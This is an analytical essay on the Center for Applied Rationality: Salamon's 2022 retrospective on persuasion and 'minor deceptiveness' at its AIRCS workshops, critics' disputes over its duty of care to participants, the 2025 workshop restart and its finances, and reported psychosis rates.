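Salamon's most detailed example is internal double crux, a technique she invented in which a person holds a conversation between two disagreeing parts of their own view. She got the idea partly from watching how mathematically minded people read textbooks. They may accept that a proof is sound and still not see why the theorem has to be true, so they argue with themselves until it becomes obvious. She wanted to do the same for beliefs about the world, by bringing together what a person would say in an argument and what they actually expect to happen.

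Salamon put many people through a version of the exercise that focused on AI risk and took around 90 minutes. They asked themselves whether the risk was real, and even whether words such as "AI" referred to anything sensible. The aim was to reach a view that the whole person could accept and that was more likely to be right. Salamon had meant to improve people's reasoning and had told herself not to persuade anyone. But she gave the exercise a prominent place at AIRCS and the MIRI summer fellows programme largely because it often persuaded people to take AI risk seriously.

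Designing an exercise with good intentions does not prevent this kind of error. Suppose one exercise convinces 30 out of 100 guests, 25 of them because they understand the argument better. Another convinces 50, but only 20 for that reason. A workshop that keeps the more convincing exercise will choose the second, though it teaches less. It would help to also count the guests who leave less worried, since an honest inquiry should sometimes end that way. Salamon gives no such count.

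Salamon came to suspect that internal double crux often let people's more verbal reasoning overpower the rest of their mind, even when that reasoning was wrong. A man she calls Bob had burnt out badly doing AI safety work. After an internal double crux session with her, he happily reported that he was no longer very worried about burnout. He went back to AI safety work and burnt out badly again about a year later. She knew of several similar stories, about other people and other inner conflicts, which led her to think that people often used the technique to talk themselves into something they already had a motive to believe.

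Bob's story isn't enough to support that conclusion. He might have gone back without the session, and someone who has burnt out once may well burn out again in the same line of work. A participant replied that the teaching they remembered was explicitly designed to prevent what Salamon described, by having people stay open to either answer and not let their verbal side belittle the other. They said they had become much better at listening to their less verbal side, and asked whether cases like Bob's were typical. Both accounts could be accurate, because a person who badly wants one answer can get it despite careful instructions, particularly when the person guiding the session wants it too.

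### Making AIRCS impressive

MIRI kept some of its research secret, so AIRCS guests could not judge it directly. Salamon reasoned that they could instead judge the thinking of the people they met, and she tried to make that thinking look good. She told herself she was showing guests true evidence. She now believes she started from wanting them to trust her and MIRI, and worked backwards from that.

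Salamon avoided asking ignorant questions about neural networks. She gave opinions on alignment when she could defend them as her guess at either Yudkowsky's view or the right one. She often kept quiet about ideas of her own that would probably look stupid, or that went against MIRI's accepted views and seemed likely to be wrong. She also chose classes and arranged the workshop partly to make the staff seem competent. She called this "minor deceptiveness", which she considered normal by most people's standards but still bad for honest conversation.

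Normal or not, it could mislead a guest on an important point. Someone who heard Salamon and Yudkowsky agree might reasonably have counted that as two opinions, when one was sometimes an estimate of the other with the disagreements left out. Guests and staff were also trying to impress each other. Arthur, the internship applicant, hid how much he wanted an answer.

### Cults and ordinary institutions

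Salamon also accepted that self-help groups are especially prone to becoming cults, and described one way this happens. A group first agrees that certain people can fix your psychological problems. It then comes to assume that anything in you that gets in the way of the cause is probably such a problem. This gives people with power over you permission to work on your mind. PhoenixFriend had said something close to this about debugging.

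Salamon resisted the obvious remedy of making CFAR behave more like a normal institution. She argued that academia and middle-class American culture also restrict what people can think, and she suspected that copying ordinary management and public relations had helped to kill the rationalist spirit she remembered from 2008 to 2010. She admitted that this might be defensiveness. Her own evidence supports the opposite view at least as often. The therapists' guidelines she had cited in 2021 warned against forced debugging, and ordinary rules for investigating abuse would have helped in the Brent case. CFAR seems to have adopted the manipulative habits of conventional organisations without enough of their safeguards.

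### Narrative syncing

In *Narrative Syncing* (2022), Salamon tried to name another habit she had noticed at AIRCS. She used the term for talk whose main purpose is to get a group to think or speak about something in the same way. For example, a child who says that the sand is lava is setting the rules of a game, and nobody mistakes this for a claim about sand. "It will probably rain tomorrow", by contrast, is a claim about the world, and agreeing on it doesn't make it true. Salamon didn't object to people setting rules together, but she saw a problem when they did it in sentences that sound like reports of fact.

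Salamon's example is Alec, a composite of several AIRCS participants, who asks which careers would help with AI risk. In one version, she tells him honestly that she isn't sure, mentions a few groups that are hiring, and advises him to work out his own view. He is frustrated and wonders why he came. In another, she tells him to study machine learning or computer engineering and apply to safety organisations. He is satisfied, but she feels vaguely dirty. Salamon later decided that Alec had really been asking which careers would make the community accept him as a committed member. By giving him the simple answer, she had told him this while appearing to give advice about AI. She now thinks she should have said openly that the group tried not to have an approved answer, and then offered her views as her own.

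Salamon saw two harms in the disguise. People change their beliefs in response to what they mistake for information, and they learn not to question it because disagreement now looks like disloyalty. The reaction to Taylor's doubts about short timelines fits the second harm well.

Several readers found the example of Alec unconvincing. One thought he just wanted help getting started, and compared Salamon's first answer to a cook saying "I don't know" when asked how much salt to add. Salamon conceded that the example wasn't persuasive by itself and offered another about start-ups, where a chief executive professes confidence in the plan and employees feel they must do the same, though few would bet on it at the odds that confidence implies. Her test was whether people feel pressure to agree because dissent would disrupt the group's coordination. She later wrote that she seldom used the term,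 and that it described such behaviour only from the outside and missed the sincere commitment often behind it.

### What others made of her explanation

Some people who replied to the retrospective thought it was too harsh. One commenter said CFAR had got quite far and worried that readers would remember only that it had failed. Salamon agreed that CFAR had done real good. She listed friendships, several useful classes, and workshops that left people more alert and better able to make choices for at least four days, and often to some extent for months. She also thought CFAR had probably helped effective altruism keep caring about the truth, although she was not sure which way that effect had gone.

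Unreal, a former CFAR employee, thought casual readers would conclude that a better-run CFAR would have succeeded, when in Unreal's view its task had been extremely hard. Perhaps very few people had the right qualities to begin with, and nobody knew how to recognise them. Training might take ten years to show results, and people who had always prized their intelligence reacted badly to hearing they weren't suited to the work. Salamon answered that she too was trying to describe pressures any similar group would face, and had used her own conduct because she had evidence about it.

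Unreal's point is a good reason not to blame CFAR for falling short of its largest ambitions, but it explains less about the particular faults Salamon described. Although a shortage of suitable people could keep a workshop from achieving much, it would not make an instructor hide her doubts or favour an exercise because it won converts.

Difficulty doesn't fully excuse the lack of checks either. When a reader asked whether CFAR had ever run a pre-mortem, in which people imagine that a project has failed and ask why, Salamon said it had for particular workshops and for its finances, but hardly at all for its long-term goals, and she wished it had. CFAR taught people to do something very similar with their own plans in its inner simulator class.

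The Guild of the Rose, a group that began teaching practical self-improvement in 2020, replied in July 2022 with *Carrying the Torch*. The group said it had seen many of the same problems in CFAR and had designed itself to avoid them. Members spend no more than three hours a week on it, so any change is gradual, and most of their contact is with a fixed group of about six. The leadership vets courses before members see them. Workshops cover topics such as nutrition, personal finances and emergency preparation, and members test what they learn on their own lives, including problems as small as a broken car door handle or the price of a haircut.

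These are sensible protections against some of what went wrong at CFAR, especially the pressure of several intense days with people who might hire you. They do less to provide outside tests. Salamon had hoped that everyday goals would keep CFAR honest, but she found that many of them reward influence over other people. The Guild's courses on using your voice, and its example of how to pitch it in a Zoom meeting, clearly serve goals of that kind. *Carrying the Torch* also ends by inviting readers to a free trial, and the only results it gives are members' remarks that the courses and their companions each account for about half the value.

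Tsvi's *Dangers of deference*, published that September (2022), makes a more general argument and mentions neither CFAR nor Salamon. Tsvi accepts that people often have to rely on others who know more. But someone who adopts another person's conclusion without the reasons behind it can't tell when new evidence should change it, and has less motive to look for evidence. If many people do this, a group may count one person's judgement many times as though it were independent support. Followers can also pick up beliefs that a leader only pretends to hold for public relations. Applied to AIRCS, this suggests that better motives on Salamon's part would not have been enough, because guests who had come to learn what to think about AI could have deferred to a perfectly candid teacher and still left with opinions they could not use or correct.

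### How much one leader's memory can establish

Salamon labelled the retrospective "personal guesswork" and wrote it without consulting most of the people who had roles at CFAR. She wrote mainly about her own part because that was less awkward than discussing other people's, which may overstate the importance of her motives. In the announcement of CFAR's 2025 workshops, she said she was not satisfied with either of her 2022 posts and that fear and urgency had helped create the problems.

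Her memory is good evidence of why she favoured internal double crux and kept quiet about her doubts at AIRCS, since nobody else could know her reasons and she had little to gain by inventing discreditable ones. It is much weaker evidence that these choices kept CFAR from developing an art of rationality. Judging that requires some idea of what CFAR would have achieved without them, and perhaps no such art was within reach. Records of why CFAR added and dropped classes would help, as would a comparison of how AIRCS guests fared with and without the AI risk exercise.

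The closest corroboration of Salamon's account comes from a CFAR cofounder, who commented on *Carrying the Torch* that CFAR had "dramatically failed" to guard against Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people aim at it. That supports Salamon's view that the staff were following the wrong signals, though the comment came after her post and may have been influenced by it. But the cofounder traced the pressure to a different source, what customers wanted. Hardly anyone wanted lessons in forming true beliefs, the cofounder wrote, so CFAR slipped them in among self-help techniques, and its classes had to be entertaining and at least seem effective. Customers' tastes could explain a good deal about the mainline workshops, but less about AIRCS, which had no paying customers.

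## The long pause, the 2025 restart and the dispute over whether CFAR has changed

When Salamon published her retrospective in 2022, CFAR had not run a mainline workshop for more than two years. It began 2020 with one mainline workshop and one AIRCS workshop, according to CFAR's *Updates Archive*. In early March it cancelled every in-person event for the rest of the year, including one due to start a week later. The staff first treated the gap as a sabbatical, but it outlasted the pandemic because Salamon had come to doubt what CFAR had been doing. On its home page, CFAR (2025) wrote that it had "declared narrative bankruptcy", which seems to mean it gave up its old story about why its work mattered.

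### The Czech workshops of 2022

CFAR announced a return that autumn, with four workshops in a village about 90 minutes from Prague. A couple of core staff ran them with several outside curriculum developers. They dropped the list of "bugs" and instead asked guests what they wanted. The workshops were free, partly because the material was experimental and partly because the organisers no longer wanted to present a workshop as a product.

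A doctor named Gregory commented on the EA Forum announcement, telling readers, "for heaven's sake, just don't go". He argued that CFAR's candour about the Brent case did not show that it had become safe. He said that even if a doctor frankly described a series of grossly incompetent mistakes, it might still be right to stop them from practising. He wanted evidence of better safeguards but had found only an old update in which CFAR said it had reformed various things.

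A past participant thought medicine was the wrong comparison because doctors' mistakes so often kill people, whereas nobody bans a film director for a few failures. The participant placed residential events about psychology somewhere between medicine and film directing. Gregory answered that most jobs involving other people include a few tasks, usually to do with safety, where almost no failure is tolerable. A teacher can plan lessons badly and keep the job, but would probably lose it after letting an assistant try to take a pupil away from a school trip.

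Gregory was right about that, because the Brent case was a failure of this kind, though CFAR had since stopped running programmes for minors. Someone on CFAR's side replied that adults should not expect it to be "vetting a particularly careful or safe environment particularly reliably", and that this often didn't decide whether they came. One of the project's two leaders promised to reduce risks as far as the organisers reasonably could. Another reader then asked whether there was a code of conduct or a named person to handle concerns, but nobody in the thread answered. Adults can choose to accept a risk, but they need to know whether such safeguards exist before they choose.

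### What changed in 2025

CFAR ran no mainline workshops in the next two years. In June 2025 Davis Kingsley, a long-time instructor, offered to teach some classes at Arbor Summer Camp. Other instructors joined in, and the classes became a mini-workshop, which Kingsley (2025) wrote left the staff eager to do more. CFAR charged $750 for it, on top of $450 for the camp. In September CFAR announced two full pilot workshops, which it went on to run in California in November and near Austin, Texas, in January 2026.

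The format was unchanged, and about two-thirds of the content was familiar. The rest was mostly about what CFAR calls "honoring who-ness", which means using the techniques without overriding parts of yourself that you don't understand. Planned topics included where people find the energy for hard or socially risky work, pride in craftsmanship, and "surprise logs", in which people note when their reactions surprise them. Salamon told one reader that she no longer liked internal double crux.

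CFAR changed more about its staff and purpose than about its classes. All the instructors now work very part-time for hourly pay. Many earlier instructors worked 60 or more hours a week, a strain Salamon compared to life in a touring band. She thinks part-time staff can discuss closing CFAR more freely, since most have other work and sources of meaning. CFAR no longer tells guests, staff or donors that their sacrifices will help with AI risk.

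CFAR's year-end fundraising post listed principles that Salamon said she would review every three months. One is that people who deeply change someone else should let that person change them too. The most demanding is that CFAR should not depend on placing heavy burdens on people who can't judge for themselves whether those burdens are worthwhile. Staff should not end up with worse lives because of CFAR, and guests should try a technique because it makes sense to them, not because an instructor is charismatic. Salamon plans to close CFAR if it can't find a way to meet this standard. She also listed principles that readers might wrongly assume CFAR had, including making safety and vetting the top priority.

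### Money, and what followed in 2026

CFAR had about $129,000 when it asked for donations, enough for around four months. The November workshop had lost about $28,400. CFAR expected to run about four workshops in 2026 and lose about $130,600 on them, which is four times the November loss plus $17,000, apparently for a venue in Austin. It also budgeted $72,000 for administration, $25,000 for developing classes, and $20,000 to $50,000 for its own venue in Bodega Bay, California, after rentals and savings. These total about $250,000 to $280,000, roughly twice what it had.

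The workshop fee now ranged from $2,000 to $5,000 depending on income, and 25 guests paying the full price would have made a workshop profitable. CFAR set a basic fundraising target of $125,000 and a higher one of $200,000. Salamon wrote that if the new approach couldn't pay for itself, she would rather close CFAR than go back to the old one. In an emergency, CFAR could sell the venue, which would cover a few years of spending.

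CFAR reported in 2026 on the funding site Manifund that the fundraiser had fallen short of its goal. The donations still helped pay for the workshops that followed. In June CFAR announced its next workshop, for 30 September to 4 October in the San Francisco Bay Area. It had held none since January and was well behind the four it had budgeted for.

CFAR wrote that the November workshop "went quite well". Outside accounts are scarce, which one participant gave as a reason for writing *My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop*, published in February 2026.

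CFAR was also considering bringing back Smith, despite the 2018 decision that Salamon now said had been about him. She had worked closely with him for two years at a CFAR spin-off and found it "comfortable, wholesome, and generative". She also wanted another staff member who remembered CFAR's early failures. But she thought his way of talking was somewhat more charismatic than CFAR now wanted from its instructors. In January 2026 CFAR's staff page still listed him among former staff, and the team list on Manifund did not include him.

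Salamon announced the idea in the fundraising post so that anyone who objected could decline to donate. CFAR had been much less open about such decisions before. But refusing to donate is a weak check on staffing, because guests bear most of the risk if an appointment goes badly.

### Whose interests came first

Duncan Sabien, the former curriculum director, gave the harshest response to the restart. He had not dealt with CFAR since 2019. He wrote under the September announcement that he would strongly discourage his friends and family from going. Guests spend days questioning their goals and values, away from home and among instructors with higher status, and he did not trust some of the staff to look after people in that state. He had told at least one of them so by email in June 2022 and received no reply.

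Sabien said he had seen certain staff put their own agendas ahead of participants' interests, often without making those agendas explicit. The agendas were not only about AI. He thought more than 95 per cent of participants had no such problem, and that the exceptions were people some staff thought they could use. He had once assumed that everyone at CFAR felt bound to guests much as a doctor is to patients, but gradually discovered that this was not so.

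Salamon disagreed. She wrote that she "did and do feel a duty of care", and that she had generally told people when she had an aim such as recruiting them for AI safety. The mistakes she had admitted concerned narrative syncing and how she had shaped the community. She did not believe the staff had failed to be honest or kind, to keep confidences, or to think about participants' well-being. When a reader pointed out that people who disclose a conflict of interest usually remain just as biased, she said that might be true and that she hadn't meant to claim otherwise.

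A former colleague from AIRCS largely supported her. The colleague remembered that the website openly described those workshops as recruitment and that circling made up about a quarter of the content. Staff might spend days in deep personal conversation with a guest, then decide quite quickly in a meeting that the guest hadn't made the cut. That could feel callous, but the colleague knew of no case in which staff had exploited or mistreated anyone, and invited evidence to the contrary. This is useful testimony about AIRCS, but Sabien's charge also covered other workshops and aims that staff might have hidden from colleagues.

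Salamon's position is consistent but limited. An instructor could truthfully tell 25 guests that she recruits for AI safety, keep their secrets and make sure they get some sleep, then spend every evening with the five who are best at mathematics and invite only those five back. She would have deceived nobody, but all 25 would have learned which talents and opinions win approval. Her treatment of staff is a separate matter, because a leader can manipulate colleagues into working harder and still be honest with the guests.

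The distinction is harder to maintain after the fundraising post, published about three months later. In it, Salamon's main complaint about the old workshops was that she and many of her colleagues had tried to do something "to" guests without always making as much effort to listen to them. She said she had judged guests mostly by whether they might do AI safety work, give money or spread the group's culture, and had been too tired to care much about what else they could do. This describes how staff treated individuals as well as the culture around them. Her 2022 account of AIRCS raises a similar problem, because a guest who knew that MIRI was hiring still would not have known that one exercise was prominent largely because it won people over.

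Much of the disagreement is therefore about what a duty of care requires. Salamon may well have met a duty to be honest and considerate. But Sabien meant a duty to put participants' interests ahead of one's own aims, and Salamon's own account suggests that she sometimes fell short of that.

Her account does not support Sabien's more serious claim, that some staff manoeuvred particular people for purposes they kept hidden. He gave no examples. One reader objected that this would leave CFAR under a suspicion it could never answer, and Sabien replied that he was being as specific as his constraints allowed. That may be true, but outsiders have little basis for judging the claim except his reputation and his three years on the staff.

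Sabien is right that satisfied participants can't refute his warning. CFAR's home page gives an average of 9.2 out of 10 for how glad participants were that they came. If 95 out of every 100 answered 9.6 and the other five answered 2, the average would still be 9.2. Sabien also inferred that nearly half of voters agreed with his warning because its vote total was −2 after 18 people had voted, but 18 forum readers are a poor sample of CFAR's participants.

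Sabien also worried that several people he trusted to care about participants, including Galef, were no longer there. The staff page lists three directors. Salamon chairs the board and a second director also teaches for CFAR, so staff hold a majority on the board that would receive a complaint about staff. Salamon wrote candidly in September that she was not very good at spotting bad character and didn't know whether her team was either. In 2019, CFAR had given that weakness as the reason it needed procedures that didn't depend on its people's judgement. Neither the announcement nor the fundraising post sets out a procedure for complaints.

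### Can CFAR stop distorting how a group thinks?

Tsvi, whose essay on deference had described how groups come to rely on one person's judgement, raised a different doubt. He had found CFAR very helpful, and said many others had too, but thought the way the group worked had "not infrequently" damaged people's thinking. He thought CFAR, and perhaps Salamon in particular, had not done nearly enough to treat newcomers as authors of the group's story. He compared the problem to a hydra because CFAR had tried several fixes without reaching the underlying cause, which he found hard to identify.

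Salamon accepted most of this. She agreed that the problem was hard to patch, and said this was more or less why the restart had taken five years. It was also why she had first tried her ideas in a couple of smaller workshops, called the new workshops pilots, and kept open the option of quitting. She said that Tsvi was still mostly pessimistic about her plans but that she was not.

After the November workshop, Salamon wrote that the problem of power over guests "looks solved". She had felt relaxed around the participants, and instructors had enjoyed reading the exit surveys. More guests than usual had remarked on how friendly rationalists were. The most popular activity was Questing, a three-and-a-half-hour session. Guests took turns working on whatever they liked while a partner helped at their direction. Similar activities had left many earlier guests feeling hurried or attacked. Jack Carroll,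 an instructor, said that they had felt like an "avatar" of CFAR at the old workshops and had often hidden outside class, but now didn't feel they were selling anything.

"Looks solved" is too strong a claim to base on one full workshop and a small trial. The signs Salamon lists are mostly about mood, and people can defer to instructors they like at least as easily as to instructors who make them nervous. A better test would be to ask guests what they think about some disputed questions before they arrive and again a few months later. If their answers had moved towards the staff's views and they could not explain why, the old problem would still be there. A reader who runs a survey of the LessWrong community suggested a similar test, in which CFAR and other groups would ask their members the same questions. Some of these groups would not teach rationality and could serve as controls.

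The changes in CFAR's incentives are more convincing evidence that it has changed than the mood is. Its staff no longer have to deliver recruits, and most of them could leave without losing their livelihood. But CFAR now needs guests who will pay up to $5,000, and it offers a refund to anyone who decides within a couple of weeks that the workshop wasn't worth it. The refund protects guests' money but gives instructors another reason to teach what people enjoy, and one of CFAR's cofounders had blamed that pressure for its earlier failures. Salamon listed the lack of real-world checks on what guests learn as an unsolved puzzle. A reader offered to supply data problems with known answers, but she wasn't sure how they would fit with a retreat where people are supposed to be fully present.

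Another reader, who had attended a 2018 workshop, doubted that CFAR could completely avoid treating guests as people to work on while it had designated teachers and students who might never meet again. Salamon replied that good traditions manage to teach without doing this. She may be right, but most of those traditions have much more time with their students than the four and a half days of a CFAR workshop.

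### The psychosis figures

CFAR's September announcement advised people with a history of mania, hypomania or psychosis not to come, or at least to talk to a psychiatrist first. It also asked guests not to bring cannabis or other recreational drugs. Adele Lopez, a LessWrong user, was disturbed that CFAR could treat the mental health warning as routine. She argued that rationality is largely the skill of telling what is real, which people lose in psychosis, so a good workshop ought to help those prone to it. She thought the main benefit of the workshops was networking, which people can do without such risks.

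Salamon replied that she had spent about 200 hours over 15 years trying to understand the subject. People who run meditation retreats and other psychological workshops had told her that their events occasionally set off such episodes too. She suspected the common cause was the mind trying to reorganise itself. Lopez suspected the cause was drastic changes to a person's self-image, especially when other people push for them.

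Salamon also said that about 1,800 people had attended CFAR events of four and a half days or longer, and that she knew of two full-blown manic or psychotic episodes during or shortly after these events. The first was in CFAR's early years. The second was in about 2018 and seemed to follow the person's use of cannabis from another participant. For comparison, she knew of one episode among people who were due to attend but had not yet done so.

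Two in 1,800 is about 0.11 per cent, or one in 900, over a short period. If "shortly after" means within two weeks, the same rate sustained for a year would affect nearly 3 per cent of people. But two cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The true risk could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 7,000 to one in 250.

The number of attendees is also uncertain, because CFAR's totals count some guests more than once. Its home page lists 1,317 workshop alumni, which, if correct, raises the rate to about one in 660. Some people may also have become ill after going home and never told CFAR, and others may have cancelled without giving the real reason.

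The comparison group doesn't solve this, because Salamon did not say how many people were in it or how long they had waited. Her figures are compatible with a much higher daily risk around a workshop than before it, or with about the same risk. Suppose the group also had about 1,800 people, who waited two months on average, and that she would have heard about any episode that occurred within 15 days of a workshop's start. The daily risk would then be eight times higher around a workshop. If people waited only two weeks and she would have heard about any episode that occurred within 30 days, the two risks would be about equal.

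Lopez said the data made it plausible that CFAR was not especially bad, though she still thought psychosis was far too common in the wider community. She knew of only one case from the Mormon congregation she grew up in. Salamon guessed that Mormons might be unusually good at avoiding psychosis, and agreed that each case deserved a proper review.

The warning makes sense even without a reliable rate. According to Salamon, the early participant had a milder episode a couple of years before attending, and the later one may have had one too. A clear warning before they signed up would have given both a reason to stay away or ask a doctor.
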